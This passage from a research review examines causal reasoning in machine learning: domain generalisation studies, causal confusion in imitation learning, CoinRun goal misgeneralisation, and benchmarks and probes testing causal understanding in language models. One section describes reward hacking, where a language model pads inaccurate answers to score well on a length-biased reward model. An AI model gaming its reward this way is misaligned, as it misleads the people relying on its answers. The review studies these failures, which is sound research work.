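*Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?* (Nastl and Hardt, 2024) directly compares causes with other features, which the studies of training methods do not. It covers 16 prediction tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of each task using published research and expert advice. They counted a feature as a clear cause if it almost certainly influences the target and the target is unlikely to influence it. A wider set of "arguably causal" features also includes possible causes and features that may be both causes and effects.

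In the diabetes task, for example, the environments are racial groups. Of 25 features, Nastl and Hardt counted four as clear causes, including education and former smoking. The wider set has 17, including obesity and diet. Six, such as high blood pressure and heart disease, are effects of diabetes.

They trained about 42,000 models for the main comparison, and found:

| Comparison | Result |
|---|---|
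| Accuracy in new environments | Models with all features best, within the margin of error, in 16 of 16 tasks |
| Loss of accuracy in new environments | Significantly smaller with all features than with clear causes in 7 of 16 tasks |
| Models with clear causes only | Little more than a guess of the most common answer in 7 of 16 tasks |
| Adding effects of the target to its causes | Better accuracy in new environments in 5 of 5 tasks |
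| IRM and four other causal training methods | No better than standard training on the arguably causal features in 8 of 8 tasks |

Algorithms that infer causes from data did not help either. One classified the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year as a cause of unemployment, when it is more plausibly a result.

One reason for these findings is that the clear causes often contain little information. In two intensive-care tasks, Nastl and Hardt identified only five clear causes among 7,491 features. They also tested 500 random sets of features for each task, and almost none did significantly better than the full set, so the conclusion does not depend on a few mistakes in sorting the features. The exceptions were all in the task of predicting whether a pupil answers a question correctly. Leaving out the skill that the question tests, such as rounding, improved accuracy in new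 environments, although the skill clearly affects the answer.

Nastl and Hardt say that their findings do not contradict causal theory. In that theory, causal predictors have the lowest worst-case error if the data include all direct causes of the target, the mechanism that produces the target never changes, and the other variables may change by any amount. Nastl and Hardt doubt that ordinary datasets meet these conditions. They also point out that the same classifier is best in every environment if the environments differ only in how common each combination of features is. Richens and Everitt's theorem on distribution shifts does not cover this case, because it assumes that no single policy is best under every distribution.

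In *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025) examined three of the tasks in which causal features had done worst. They found that many of the supposed causes, such as place of birth and race in the income task, had the least stable relations to the target, while many other features had very stable ones. A true and complete set of causes should not behave like this, so they suspect that some features were mislabelled as causes or that some confounders were not recorded.

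They also ran a simulation in which the target is

y = ax + s(b·r) + noise,

where x is the causal feature, r stands for the non-causal ones, and s is 1 in training. Take one feature of each kind, with a = b = 1 and a variance of 1 for x, r and the noise. A model that uses both features has an average squared error of 1 if s stays at 1, and 5 if s changes to −1. A model that uses only x has an error of 2 in both cases. The model with both features is better as long as s stays above 0.5, meaning that the unstable relation keeps more than half its strength. This supports the view that causal features pay off only after large shifts. But if the equation describes how y arises, r is a cause of y too, so the simulation really compares a stable feature with an unstable one.

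Nastl and Hardt's results refute the advice to predict from causes alone, at least for ordinary tabular data with moderate shifts. The results are compatible with the theorem on distribution shifts, which concerns low regret after a far wider range of changes and does not imply that a predictor should ignore symptoms. For example, a doctor who understands that diabetes raises blood pressure can still use blood pressure to diagnose it.

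### When the causal model adapts more slowly

Another argument for causal models is that they should adapt faster. If a change affects one mechanism, a system with the correct causal model has to relearn only that mechanism, while a system whose model reverses cause and effect has to relearn several. Yoshua Bengio and other researchers conjectured in 2020 that the correct causal model would adapt fastest. Le Priol, Bengio and colleagues (2021) found in *An Analysis of the Adaptation Speed of Causal Models* that whether it does depends on which variable has changed.

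Le Priol and colleagues compare two models of a cause and its effect. The causal model stores the probability of the cause and the probability of the effect given the cause. The anticausal model stores the probability of the effect and the probability of the cause given the effect. Both fit the original data perfectly, and when the data changes, both adjust their parameters a little with every new case. They show that the speed of adaptation depends mainly on the squared distance between a model's old parameters and the ones that fit the new data.

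Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients have a disease, and that 80% of patients with the disease and 10% of the others have a fever. For two-valued variables, one can measure the distance by adding up the squared changes in log-odds:

| Change | Distance for the causal model | Distance for the anticausal model |
|---|---|---|
| An outbreak raises the share of patients with the disease to half | 4.8 | 11.6 |
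| A broken thermometer shows a fever in half of all patients, at random | 6.7 | 9.1 |
| A broken thermometer shows a fever in 5% of all patients, at random | 19.3 | 8.4 |

After the outbreak, the causal model has to change only the frequency of the disease, while the anticausal model has to change all three of its probabilities. With the last thermometer, the causal model has to reduce the chance of a fever reading in patients with the disease from 80% to 5%. The anticausal model also has to unlearn the link between fever and disease, but its overall fever rate only has to fall from 17% to 5%.

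Le Priol and colleagues prove that when a cause and its effect each have K possible values and the cause changes, the squared distance is at least K times as large for the anticausal model as for the causal model. They found no such guarantee for changes to the effect. In simulations with K = 20, the causal model learned faster when the cause changed. When the effect changed, the anticausal model learned faster under one way of generating the data, and neither model was consistently faster under another. Under the first way, the causal model was still faster on average when changes to the cause and to the effect were equally common.

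This is a real counterexample to the conjecture because it meets all its conditions. It weakens the practical claim that causal models are needed for fast adaptation. It does not affect the informational claim, because an agent in the theorem on shifts knows what has changed and does not have to relearn anything.

### Copying an expert for the wrong reason

A system can perform well in training without knowing what causes what. This often happens in imitation learning, which trains a system to copy an expert's recorded actions. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan et al., 2019) gives the example of a car with a dashboard light that comes on when the driver brakes. A network that sees the dashboard can predict the driver's braking from the light and ignore the pedestrian in the road. It copies the recordings well, but when it has to drive, the light comes on only after it has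 braked, so it cannot use the light to decide when to brake. Giving an imitator more information, such as a view of the dashboard, can therefore make it perform worse.

*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that the imitator in this case sees everything the expert saw, but doesn't know which parts of it caused the expert's actions. This differs from Ortega and colleagues' game with a prize in one of two boxes, where the expert knows something that the imitator cannot see.

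The misleading cue is often the expert's previous action. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) calls this the copycat problem. Suppose a driver in heavy traffic alternates between stopping and moving, and each phase lasts 20 time steps on average. A network that always repeats the previous action predicts 95% of the driver's actions correctly, but it never moves if it starts from a standstill.

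De Haan and colleagues' remedy is to train one network to imitate the expert under many different assumptions about which inputs matter, then use targeted interventions to find the right assumption. The number of possible assumptions doubles with each input, so ten inputs allow 1,024. They tested the method only in simplified settings. The method in the paper on copycat agents needs no interventions, but only because its designers already know which cue is misleading.

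*CIVIL* (2025) describes the same problem in a robot that learns to make coffee while the cup always stands next to a bowl. The robot may learn to find the cup by looking at the bowl, and then fail to find it when somebody moves the bowl. *GABRIL* (2025) uses records of where a human looks to direct the network's attention to the relevant parts of the scene. As with random recolouring, people supply causal information that the recorded demonstrations lack.

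Causal confusion shows that an agent can be competent under its training conditions without the right causal model. Imitators that rely on a misleading cue do badly once that cue changes, as one would expect if robustness depends on causal knowledge, so these cases don't contradict the theorem on shifts.

### Skilful pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent can also keep its skills in a new environment but use them for something its designers did not intend. This is called goal misgeneralisation. The standard example comes from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021). In the video game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and is rewarded only for reaching a coin, which earns 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. Langosco and colleagues then moved it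 to random places. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with the coin in the middle of the level and found that the agent still reached the end but typically ignored the coin.

*CoinRun* (2023) describes agents that trained on 100,000 different levels for 200 million time steps, with the coin at the right-hand end of every level. Going right and going for the coin always earned the same reward, so nothing in training favoured the intended goal of reaching the coin, and more data of the same kind would not have helped.

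More varied training data helped. Langosco and colleagues found that the agent missed the coin less often when they placed it at random in a larger share of the training levels. Shah and colleagues scattered coins over only the last 20% of each level, and the agent then went for coins anywhere in the level. This is good evidence that broad training can produce robustness without a built-in causal component. But the training data has to include levels where the coin isn't at the end, and here it did because the researchers intervened on the coin's position.

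The coin and the end of the level always occurred together, but only the coin caused the reward. Goal misgeneralisation can thus be a form of causal confusion about what produces reward. *Causal Machine Learning* describes experiments on three robot tasks in which a model learned what to reward from people's preferences between pairs of robot movements. The model misidentified the causes of approval even after many comparisons.

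CoinRun shows that an agent can cope with new surroundings without having the right goal. This is consistent with the theorem on shifts, which concerns low regret for a stated goal. The agent has high regret for collecting the coin but may have low regret for reaching the end of the level, and a causal model for that second goal need not include the coin.

It is less clear whether the agent has learned a goal at all. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, argues that such experiments show goal misgeneralisation only in the agent's behaviour, because the researchers did not observe what it had learned internally. The agent may be trying to reach the end of the level, or it may just have a habit of moving right and jumping over obstacles. All the examples in her review came from demonstrations, sometimes with crude differences between training and test,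 and none had caused harm in the real world.

Hadshar adds that a wrong goal can be hard to distinguish from a lack of ability. For example, a system learned to classify skin tumours photographed next to a ruler as malignant, because doctors tended to measure the dangerous ones. One could say it competently pursues the wrong goal of finding rulers, or that it cannot recognise malignant tumours. She also mentions the opposing view that the distinction may not matter, because a system that behaves as if it had the wrong goal is misaligned in practice, whatever its internal workings.

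Kenton and colleagues' test could partly settle the question for CoinRun. If the end of the level were moved to the left and the agent could discover this, an agent with the goal of reaching the end would turn round, while an agent with only a habit of moving right would keep moving right. But even an agent that passed might have learned a third goal, such as touching a wall, and an unlimited number of goals fit the training data.

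Language models can acquire wrong goals through a faulty reward. Developers often train a reward model to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score highly on it. Fokoué describes how reward models rely on correlations between people's ratings and surface features such as length, bullet points and a confident tone. Suppose people approve of 90% of accurate answers and 30% of inaccurate ones, whatever their length. If 80% of long answers and 20% of short ones are accurate, people approve of 78% of long answers and 42% of short ones. A reward model that uses only length then gives every long answer a score of 0.78. A language model can get this score by padding an inaccurate answer, although people would still approve of it only 30% of the time.

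If somebody records which answers are accurate, adjusting for accuracy, as for severity in the drug example, removes the advantage of length. Weighting accurate and inaccurate answers equally gives an approval rate of 0.60 for both long and short answers. Fokoué instead recommends an instrumental variable, which here means something that affects people's preferences only by changing the quality of answers. His example is to assign response templates at random, so that the format does not depend on the content. The language model may learn exactly what its reward favours, in which case the confusion about causes lies in the reward, whereas in CoinRun the reward was right and the agent learned something else.

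Fokoué also cites 2025 experiments in which language models confidently ascribed a false attribute to a person when the person's family name had often occurred with that attribute in the training text. To address this, he recommends causal reward models, which two 2025 papers propose. Such a model gives an answer the same score when only misleading features of the prompt change, and Fokoué calculates the score with the adjustment formula. The errors about names are causal confusion without any clear goal. They do not establish his broader claim that false statements are precisely a causal failure, because a model may also get a fact wrong when its training text was wrong or did not contain it.

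### Causal knowledge without goals

A system can have causal knowledge without pursuing any goal. Suppose engineers write a simulator of the first stove, on which the burner controls the lamp. The simulator correctly calculates what happens if somebody unscrews the bulb or lights the burner with a match, but it has no preference among the outcomes. The simulator on its own is not an agent by Kenton and colleagues' test, because its answers would stay the same even if their effects on the world changed.

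A program that estimates the effects of treatments is a more realistic example. One method, double machine learning, uses two ordinary predictors, which for the first hospital in the drug example predict recovery and treatment from severity. Among severe patients, 46% recover and 80% receive the drug, so these are the predicted rates. Treated severe patients recover 50% of the time, 4 percentage points more than predicted, and their treatment rate is 100%, 20 points more than predicted. Dividing 4 by 20 gives 0.2, the true effect of the drug. Untreated patients and mild cases give the same ratio.

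Neither predictor contains the causal conclusion, which also depends on an assumption that the program's users must supply, that severity is the only confounder. *Does Predictive Performance Translate to Causal Performance?* (2026) tested a large pre-trained model for data tables as the predictor in such calculations. It concludes that the model has practical advantages over conventional learning methods and over combinations of methods selected by experts. The complete procedure answers a question about an intervention but does not have the goal of making patients recover.

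Such systems do not contradict any of the theorems, which show only that successful action implies causal or predictive knowledge. They do show that understanding causes is not enough to make a system goal-directed. Often somebody had to pursue goals to gain the knowledge, for example by running a clinical trial, but the program that stores the results does not inherit the researchers' goals.

Whether a causal question-answering system could count as a general AI depends on the definition. Mumuni and Mumuni's definition requires autonomous, goal-driven action, so it excludes such a system. A definition based only on the range of questions a system can answer might include it.

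A causal model can easily be made part of a goal-directed system. Richens and Everitt proved that one can calculate the best policy for any goal from a correct causal model. If a hospital adds a rule that prescribes whichever option has the higher estimated recovery rate, the combined system chooses the drug, because its estimated rate is 0.70, compared with 0.50 for the alternative. If the drug later becomes harmful and somebody updates the estimates, the system adapts to the changed consequences of its actions and stops prescribing the drug.

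## Tests that separate causal understanding from pattern prediction

A language model that answers a causal question correctly may have recalled the answer, picked up a clue in the wording, or worked out the answer from a causal model, and its score does not show which. Researchers therefore change the questions in ways that should affect only some of these methods. They ask about events too recent to be in the training text, rename the variables, or invent causal rules that contradict experience. Other researchers look inside a network for a model of its surroundings and try to edit that model.

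### Familiar causes and recent news

*Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models* (Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues, 2023) reported some of the first high scores on tests of causal reasoning. In one task, GPT-4 received the names of two variables, such as altitude and temperature, and had to say which causes the other. It was right 97% of the time, about 13 percentage points better than the best earlier algorithms. It also answered 92% of counterfactual questions correctly. But GPT-4 could reproduce much of the list of pairs from memory, which suggests contamination, meaning that the training data included test items. Even without contamination, this task cannot separate recall from reasoning, because a model may have read that temperature falls with altitude.

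One control is to ask about events that happened after the training data ends. Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, built the test CausalProbe-2024 from BBC and Guardian articles of January to April 2024, which is later than the training data of the four models they tested. Each item gives a short passage and asks for the cause or the result of something in it. A system that only recalls causal facts should do much worse on new events than on old ones, while a system that reasons about causes should do about equally well. The share of correct answers for two of the models was:

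| Test | Source of the text | GPT-3.5 | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPA | Before 2011 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| e-CARE | Before 2020 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
| CausalNet | Recent, written by ChatGPT | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| CausalProbe, easy version | News from 2024 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| CausalProbe, hard version | News from 2024 | 0.67 | 0.69 |

Chi and colleagues conclude that the models mostly retrieve causal knowledge and cannot derive new causal knowledge. Their results only weakly support this, because the new questions may also be harder. Both models did better on CausalNet than on the older e-CARE, so scores do not simply fall as texts get newer. The easy and hard versions of the new questions come from the same articles, so the gap between them must be due to how the questions were written. For the hard version, GPT-3.5 made up false causes and effects as wrong options.

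Chi and colleagues also tested statistically whether the texts were in the models' training data, using the probabilities a model assigns to the least likely words of a text. These probabilities were higher for the news passages than for the older tests, which the researchers took as a sign that the passages were new to the models. Higher probabilities are usually interpreted as a sign of the opposite, because a model assigns higher probabilities to words in a text it was trained on. The publication dates are better evidence that the models had not been trained on the articles.

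### Reasoning from correlations alone

Removing the subject matter from a causal question also prevents a model from answering by recall. In *Can Large Language Models Infer Causation from Correlation?*, Jin, Liu and colleagues (2023) introduced Corr2Cause, a test in which the variables are just letters. Each item lists all the correlations and independences among two to six variables and states that there are no hidden variables. The model must then decide whether a causal claim follows.

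Suppose A and B both correlate with C but are independent of each other. If no influences exactly cancel out, only one causal graph fits, with arrows from A and B to C, so A must directly cause C. Now suppose all three variables correlate, but A and C are independent once B is known. Three graphs fit: a chain from A through B to C, the reverse chain, and B as a common cause of A and C. A directly causes B in only one of them, so the correlations don't establish that claim. A system that treats correlation as causation accepts both causal claims, whereas one that reasons about causal graphs accepts only the claim that A causes C.

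Only about 15% of the claims in the test are valid, so a system that always answers "no" is right 85% of the time. Jin and colleagues therefore report the F1 score, which is high only if a system accepts most of the valid claims and few invalid ones. In 2023, GPT-4 scored 29 out of 100, not far above the 20 that coin tossing would score. The best of the 17 models tested scored 33.

Jin and colleagues then fine-tuned models (trained them further) on about 206,000 items of this kind. The best one scored 94.7. Its score fell to 55.5 when they reworded the claims without changing their meaning, and to 67.9 when they replaced the letters A, B, C with Z, Y, X. A version of GPT-2 fell from 94.3 to 32.0 after the same renaming. A correct procedure works for any letters and any wording, so these models had partly learned the style of the items. *Causal Reasoning in Pieces* (2025) also describes high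 scores after fine-tuning that fall when the variables are relabelled.

Low scores can also mislead, because the lists of correlations average more than 400 tokens (words or parts of words) and a system may understand every step of the argument but lose track of it. In *Prompting Strategies for Enabling Large Language Models to Infer Causation from Correlation*, Sgouritsa, Aglietti and colleagues (2024) led five language models through a standard method, the PC algorithm, one question at a time. The algorithm links every pair of variables, deletes a link wherever it finds an independence, and then works out the direction of the remaining links where it can. The models did better this way, and the improvement held after renaming and rewording. Part of the early failure therefore came from difficulty organising the work, although in this study people supplied the procedure.

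### One question for each of Pearl's levels

CLadder, another test from 2023, covers association, intervention and counterfactuals. As *RE-IMAGINE* (2025) explains, an item consists of a causal graph of two-valued variables, a query, a program that computes the correct answer, and a template that turns everything into English. The following items are in the same style:

| Level | Question | Calculation | Answer |
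|---|---|---|---|
| Association | 40% of patients take a drug. Of these, 70% recover, compared with 30% of the others. Is a patient more likely to recover than not? | 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.46 | No |
| Intervention | Half of all patients are severe cases. Severe patients recover 30% of the time without the drug and 50% with it, mild patients 70% and 90%. Will giving everyone the drug raise the chance of recovery? | 0.70 with the drug, 0.50 without | Yes |
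| Counterfactual | The knob opens the gas, which lights the burner. Somebody turned the knob. Would the burner be lit if nobody had? | Set the knob to "off" and keep everything else | No |

Besides generating new items on demand, CLadder controls for memorised knowledge in two ways. Some versions replace ordinary nouns with nonsense words. Others state causal rules that contradict common sense, for example that a certain stove's lamp heats the water. If somebody unscrews the bulb, a system that relies on what it has read about stoves answers that the water still boils, while one that uses the stated rule answers that it does not.

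CLadder scores have risen a great deal since 2023. In *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026) generated 9,866 new items and tested several generations of OpenAI models. The recent ones can work as reasoning models, writing out intermediate steps before they answer. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a simple statistical classifier with no access to the causal graph, on surface features of CLadder questions, such as their length, certain words and the first, second and last number.

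| System | All items | Counterfactuals like the one in the table above |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 55.5% | 52.1% |
| GPT-4 (2023) | 71.0% | 67.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, without extended reasoning | 84.4% | 72.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, with extended reasoning | 93.5% | 93.4% |
| GPT-5.5, with extended reasoning | 94.7% | 94.0% |
| Random forest | 86.8% | 48.6% |

With extended reasoning, GPT-5.5 scored between 94% and 95% on every version of CLadder, including those with nonsense words and those with rules that contradict common sense. It did not show the sensitivity to wording that sharply lowered the fine-tuned models' scores on Corr2Cause.

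### What a high CLadder score is worth

The random forest scored 87%, which shows that a model can answer most CLadder items without any causal reasoning. It can answer the question about severe and mild patients by comparing the first two numbers, 30% and 50%, and checking whether the question says "raise" or "lower". This shortcut would fail if the drug harmed mild patients badly enough. If the drug lowered their recovery rate from 90% to 40%, for example, the overall recovery rate would be 45% if everyone took it and 60% if nobody did, even though the first two numbers would be unchanged. But Clarke and colleagues found that the shortcut almost always gives the right answer to CLadder's questions about average effects. For one other type of question, the answer depends only on whether the wording contains a "not".

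Language models can learn such patterns from examples. Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned four models that had probably never seen CLadder. The models scored between 52% and 64% before fine-tuning, and all four scored above 80% after training on 2,000 items and above 94% after 16,000. Copies of CLadder data have spread widely since 2023, so newer models may have trained on some of them. Generating fresh items does not remove this problem, because a model can learn the generator's patterns without seeing those particular items.

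The researchers also deleted information from the questions. Without the background conditions and the causal graph, the accuracy of five leading models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When some or all of the numbers were missing, which made the answer impossible to calculate, the models still scored 11 to 21 percentage points above chance. Clarke and colleagues conclude that the models most likely exploit superficial patterns learned from CLadder data.

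That conclusion goes further than the deletions justify. Clarke and colleagues expected any causal reasoner to drop to 50% accuracy once a number was missing, but sensible guessing does better. If the question gives a recovery rate of 80% with the drug and omits the rate without it, "the drug helps" is a good guess. If both rates were equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%, guessing that the drug helps only when the given rate is above 50% would be right 75% of the time. Even without any numbers, common sense can help in stories about familiar things. The deletions therefore show that CLadder often does not require causal calculation, but they do not show how the models answer the complete questions.

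On the counterfactual items, the random forest did no better than chance, while the reasoning models answered about 94% correctly. The surface clues that Clarke and colleagues gave the forest therefore do not explain the models' accuracy on these items, though the models may still have learned a subtler pattern from CLadder data.

Some of the evidence for brittleness may apply only to models that answer without extended reasoning. In one question, deleting "hard" from "hard-working" lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy over repeated runs from 100% to about 0%. On an almost identical question with other variable names, its accuracy was 8% before any change to the wording. These questions ask for an overall probability, like the association item above. On questions of this type, GPT-5.2 averaged 75% without extended reasoning and 99% with it.

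Language models do much worse on CounterBench, another set of counterfactual questions. *Better Think Thrice* (2026) notes that they scored close to chance when CounterBench first appeared. In Clarke and colleagues' tests, GPT-5.6 Sol with extended reasoning was right only 52% of the time, while the random forest trained on CLadder reached 79%. A model that gets 93% on CLadder's counterfactuals probably has some ability on similar ones, and the researchers' prompt, which allowed only a one-word answer, may have affected the result. CounterBench is also a poor measure of causal reasoning, because about four in five of its questions can be answered from surface clues. The scores cast doubt on whether success on CLadder carries over to other tests, but they aren't conclusive.

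### Questions that the data cannot answer

*When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that CLadder is a closed test, because the question supplies the causal graph and all the numbers needed. In practice, somebody first has to decide whether the available information is sufficient. If the first hospital in the drug example never recorded severity, its records cannot show whether the drug helps. A system that matches patterns still reports the difference in recovery rates between treated and untreated patients, while a system with a causal model detects the unrecorded confounder and declines to answer.

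*CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tests causal understanding directly. A program creates a causal model, generates data from it and has a language model write a story around it. In one story, a subsidy encourages farmers to irrigate their fields, and unmeasured soil permeability affects both irrigation and erosion. The tested system reads the story and analyses the data with code it writes itself. It has to estimate an effect, choose variables to adjust for, or say that the effect is not identifiable. Changing the story and the variable names had little influence on the results.

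Leban and colleagues ran each of 12 systems three times on a realistic exam of 100 tasks and a hard exam of 200. The pass rate covers tasks with a definite right answer, including those where the right answer is to abstain:

| System | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96% | 90% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 69% | 85% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 74% | 84% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81% | 69% |
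| Gemma 4 26B | 59% | 47% |

Claude Fable 5.1 did worse on the easier exam partly because its provider's safety filter blocked some tasks, so a low score can reflect something other than causal ability. The researchers removed stories that triggered the filter from the hard exam.

Every system recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. Their most common reasoning error was to claim that an effect is identifiable when it is not. Leban and colleagues report that even models that correctly handled nearly all the identifiable effects abstained on only about half of the unidentifiable ones. The error usually involved an instrument, such as the subsidy, which affects erosion only through irrigation. Some farmers never irrigate, whatever the subsidy, so the data cannot show how irrigation would affect their fields or what its average effect over all fields would be. Economists often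 estimate effects from instruments by adding assumptions, such as that irrigation has the same effect everywhere. A system that made this assumption without stating it would fail the task, although its method might be acceptable in an economics paper.

The systems were also overconfident in their numerical estimates. Their 95% intervals contained the true value less than 95% of the time, and in about three quarters of the misses the interval was centred correctly but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra's high pass rates show that a current language model can recognise unanswerable questions, but most of the others are still weak at this. On fully specified questions, language models no longer get the near-random scores they got in 2023.

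### Reading and editing a network's board

A network's answers to questions are indirect evidence of a causal model or world model, so some researchers look for one inside the network. The best-known example is Othello-GPT, from *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022). Othello is a game in which players place discs on a board of 64 squares and turn over their opponent's. Li and colleagues trained a small GPT-type network to predict the next move from the list of previous moves. They did not give it the board or the rules.

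After training on 20 million randomly generated games, the model gave an illegal move as its top prediction only 0.01% of the time. It was almost as accurate when the researchers left a quarter of all possible games out of the training data, so it could not simply have memorised games. But it might still have learned many rules of thumb about which moves tend to follow which.

Li and colleagues then trained probes, small classifiers that take the network's internal activations and estimate whether each square is empty, black or white. The best probes misclassified about 1.7% of squares. Because a probe may compute the board on its own from traces of the move list, the researchers also trained probes on an untrained network with random weights. These probes misclassified about 26% of squares, so training had made the board much easier to read from the activations.

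To test whether the network uses this information, the researchers changed its activations mid-game until the probe decoded a different board, for example one with a white disc turned black. If the network uses its representation of the board, it should predict the moves that are legal on the edited board. The predictions should stay the same if the probe has only found a by-product that has no effect on them.

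Li and colleagues made 1,000 such edits and counted each illegal move the model predicted and each legal move it missed as an error. Judged by the new board, the predictions contained an average of 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For boards that no legal game can produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The result on these impossible boards is strong evidence against memorisation, because no list of past games could contain them.

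Li and colleagues needed fairly complex probes, but Neel Nanda and others found in 2023 that a simple linear probe is enough if it classifies each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent. Editing the model's representation of the board then only requires adding a fixed pattern to its activations. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on the game and found similar board features in them.

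### Is the editing test circular?

Richens and colleagues warn that editing an agent's supposed world model to establish that it has one "risks circular reasoning". The method requires the agent to adapt its behaviour consistently after the edit. In their view, this amounts to assuming that the agent has low regret under interventions, and Richens and Everitt proved that such an agent must have a causal model.

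A researcher who assumes that edits to a network consistently produce the expected moves could mistakenly report a world model. They could try edits in many places, keep the ones that produce those moves, and dismiss the rest as edits to the wrong place. Some of the edits they keep might have worked by luck, which testing on new cases would reveal.

Li and colleagues chose each edit using the probe's output and then checked the predicted moves, so they did not assume consistency. If the predictions had not changed, the experiment would have counted against the network's use of a board. They also intervened on the network's activations, whereas Richens and Everitt's theorem is about changes in the environment that the agent knows about and handles well. Editing activations can show that one part of the network controls another, even if the network does not handle a changed environment well.

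The editing test shows less than the phrase "world model" suggests. Richens and colleagues distinguish a representation of the present state, such as the position of the discs, from a model that predicts the next state for each action. A probe for the board finds only the state. The network must somehow update the board after every move, but the edits do not show how accurately it knows the rules in general.

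Their own method recovers the transition probabilities from the agent's choices. It doesn't need access to the activations or a trained probe, so the knowledge it finds clearly lies in the agent rather than in a probe. But it may miss knowledge that a probe could detect in an agent that plans badly. Only probes and edits can show where in the network the information is and whether the network uses it.

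### Accurate directions from an incoherent map

A network can predict the next step almost perfectly without a coherent model of its surroundings. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, where they trained networks on the sequences of turns in Manhattan taxi routes. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was legal, and probes could usually identify the current intersection from the networks' activations.

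Producing legal turns is weak evidence that a network has learned a map. In a perfect grid of two-way streets, a lost driver can legally go straight, left or right at every corner. Vafa and colleagues therefore compared longer continuations. A network with a correct map should accept the same continuations after any two routes that lead to the same intersection and have the same destination. If the routes lead to different intersections, it should accept at least some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

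Networks trained on efficient routes mostly failed these tests. The one trained on shortest routes passed for only about a tenth of the pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. When the researchers reconstructed the street map implied by a network's routes, it contained streets that do not exist, some of which would have had to pass over other streets.

The errors caused failures when conditions changed. When the researchers overruled 1% of the network's turns and made it continue from another street, the share of valid routes fell from almost 100% to about two thirds. A network with an accurate map would have found another valid route. This agrees with the theoretical results on robustness.

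A network trained on random walks through the city handled detours much better and scored higher on the tests of its map, although it too was imperfect. Random actions in the training data had a similar benefit in Ghosh's simulated teams. Vafa and colleagues also applied their tests to Othello. The network trained on random games passed almost completely, while one trained on championship games did badly. The Othello and taxi studies are compatible because training only on skilful play or efficient routes gives a network little information about the rest of the board or city.

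The continuation tests are strict and can make a useful map look worthless. A network that wrongly treats one street near the destination as closed may reject a few valid continuations and so fail for many pairs of routes. The detours help because they measure how much such errors impair navigation.

### Planetary orbits without a law of gravity

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on the orbits of planets in simulated solar systems. The network learned to predict future positions very accurately. They then fine-tuned it on a small amount of new data to predict the gravitational force on a planet. If the network had learned Newtonian mechanics, it should have needed only a few examples to predict forces correctly elsewhere, because the same law determines both orbits and forces.

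The predicted forces were inaccurate. When an algorithm searched for the formula that best described them, it found physically meaningless expressions instead of Newton's law, and a different one for each sample of solar systems. The researchers ran a similar test with Othello. After fine-tuning, a network often reconstructed the wrong board, but one with the same legal next moves as the right board. It seemed to have grouped positions by what mattered for its training task.

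A network could have the relevant information and still fail this test if a small amount of fine-tuning does not bring it out. The network also had little need to represent forces to predict the orbits, because an undisturbed planet follows an ellipse, and a network can extend the ellipse without representing what keeps the planet on it. If a second star passed by, the ellipse would be wrong, while Newton's law would still give the right path. The failure is to be expected of a system trained only to forecast in unchanged conditions.

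In *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied that small changes to the training make a large difference. They had the network predict positions as continuous numbers and added noise to its inputs, and it learned to fit ellipses to the orbits. When they also restricted it to the most recent positions, it could no longer rely on the shape of the whole orbit, and it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. The restriction builds in the physical assumption that what happens next depends only on the immediate past, but the designers did not have to supply the law of gravity.

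## Tests that vary goals and environments to separate the three capacities

A robot that gets hot water in half its attempts may be repeating movements from training, planning with knowledge of what its actions do, or planning with knowledge of what causes what. A tester can't tell which from the score, because all three methods lead the robot to turn the same knob. The tester has to create situations in which the methods lead to different actions, and should change only one thing at a time so that a failure has few possible explanations.

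### A design for two small kitchens

The theorems on changed environments and multi-step goals suggest varying both the environment and the goal. The following design is based on those theorems and is not a published test.

The setup reuses the two stoves and the electric kettle. The stoves look alike to an observer, since in both the burner lights half the time and matches the lamp 90% of the time. But in kitchen A the burner controls the lamp, and in kitchen B the lamp controls the burner. The robot has one attempt to get hot water, using either the stove or the kettle, which works 30% of the time.

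The tests compare four systems. The memorised policy turns the knob, as it did in training. The task-general planner can predict exactly what each action does in an unchanged kitchen, but it can't tell whether the burner controls the lamp or the lamp controls the burner. The causally informed agent can make the same predictions and can also tell which controls which, perhaps because it once lit the burner with a match. The goal-less predictor has learned from recordings which things usually occur together. In the table, the number before each slash is for kitchen A and the number after it is for kitchen B. The numbers are chances of success, except in the question.

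| Test | Memorised policy | Task-general planner | Causally informed agent | Goal-less predictor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training goal, nothing changed | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.5 | Does not act |
| New goal: hot water without a flame | 0 / 0 | 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.3 / 0.3 | Does not act |
| Training goal, somebody removes the bulb and tells the robot | 0.5 / 0.1 | 0.5 / 0.1 or 0.3 / 0.3 | 0.5 / 0.3 | Does not act |
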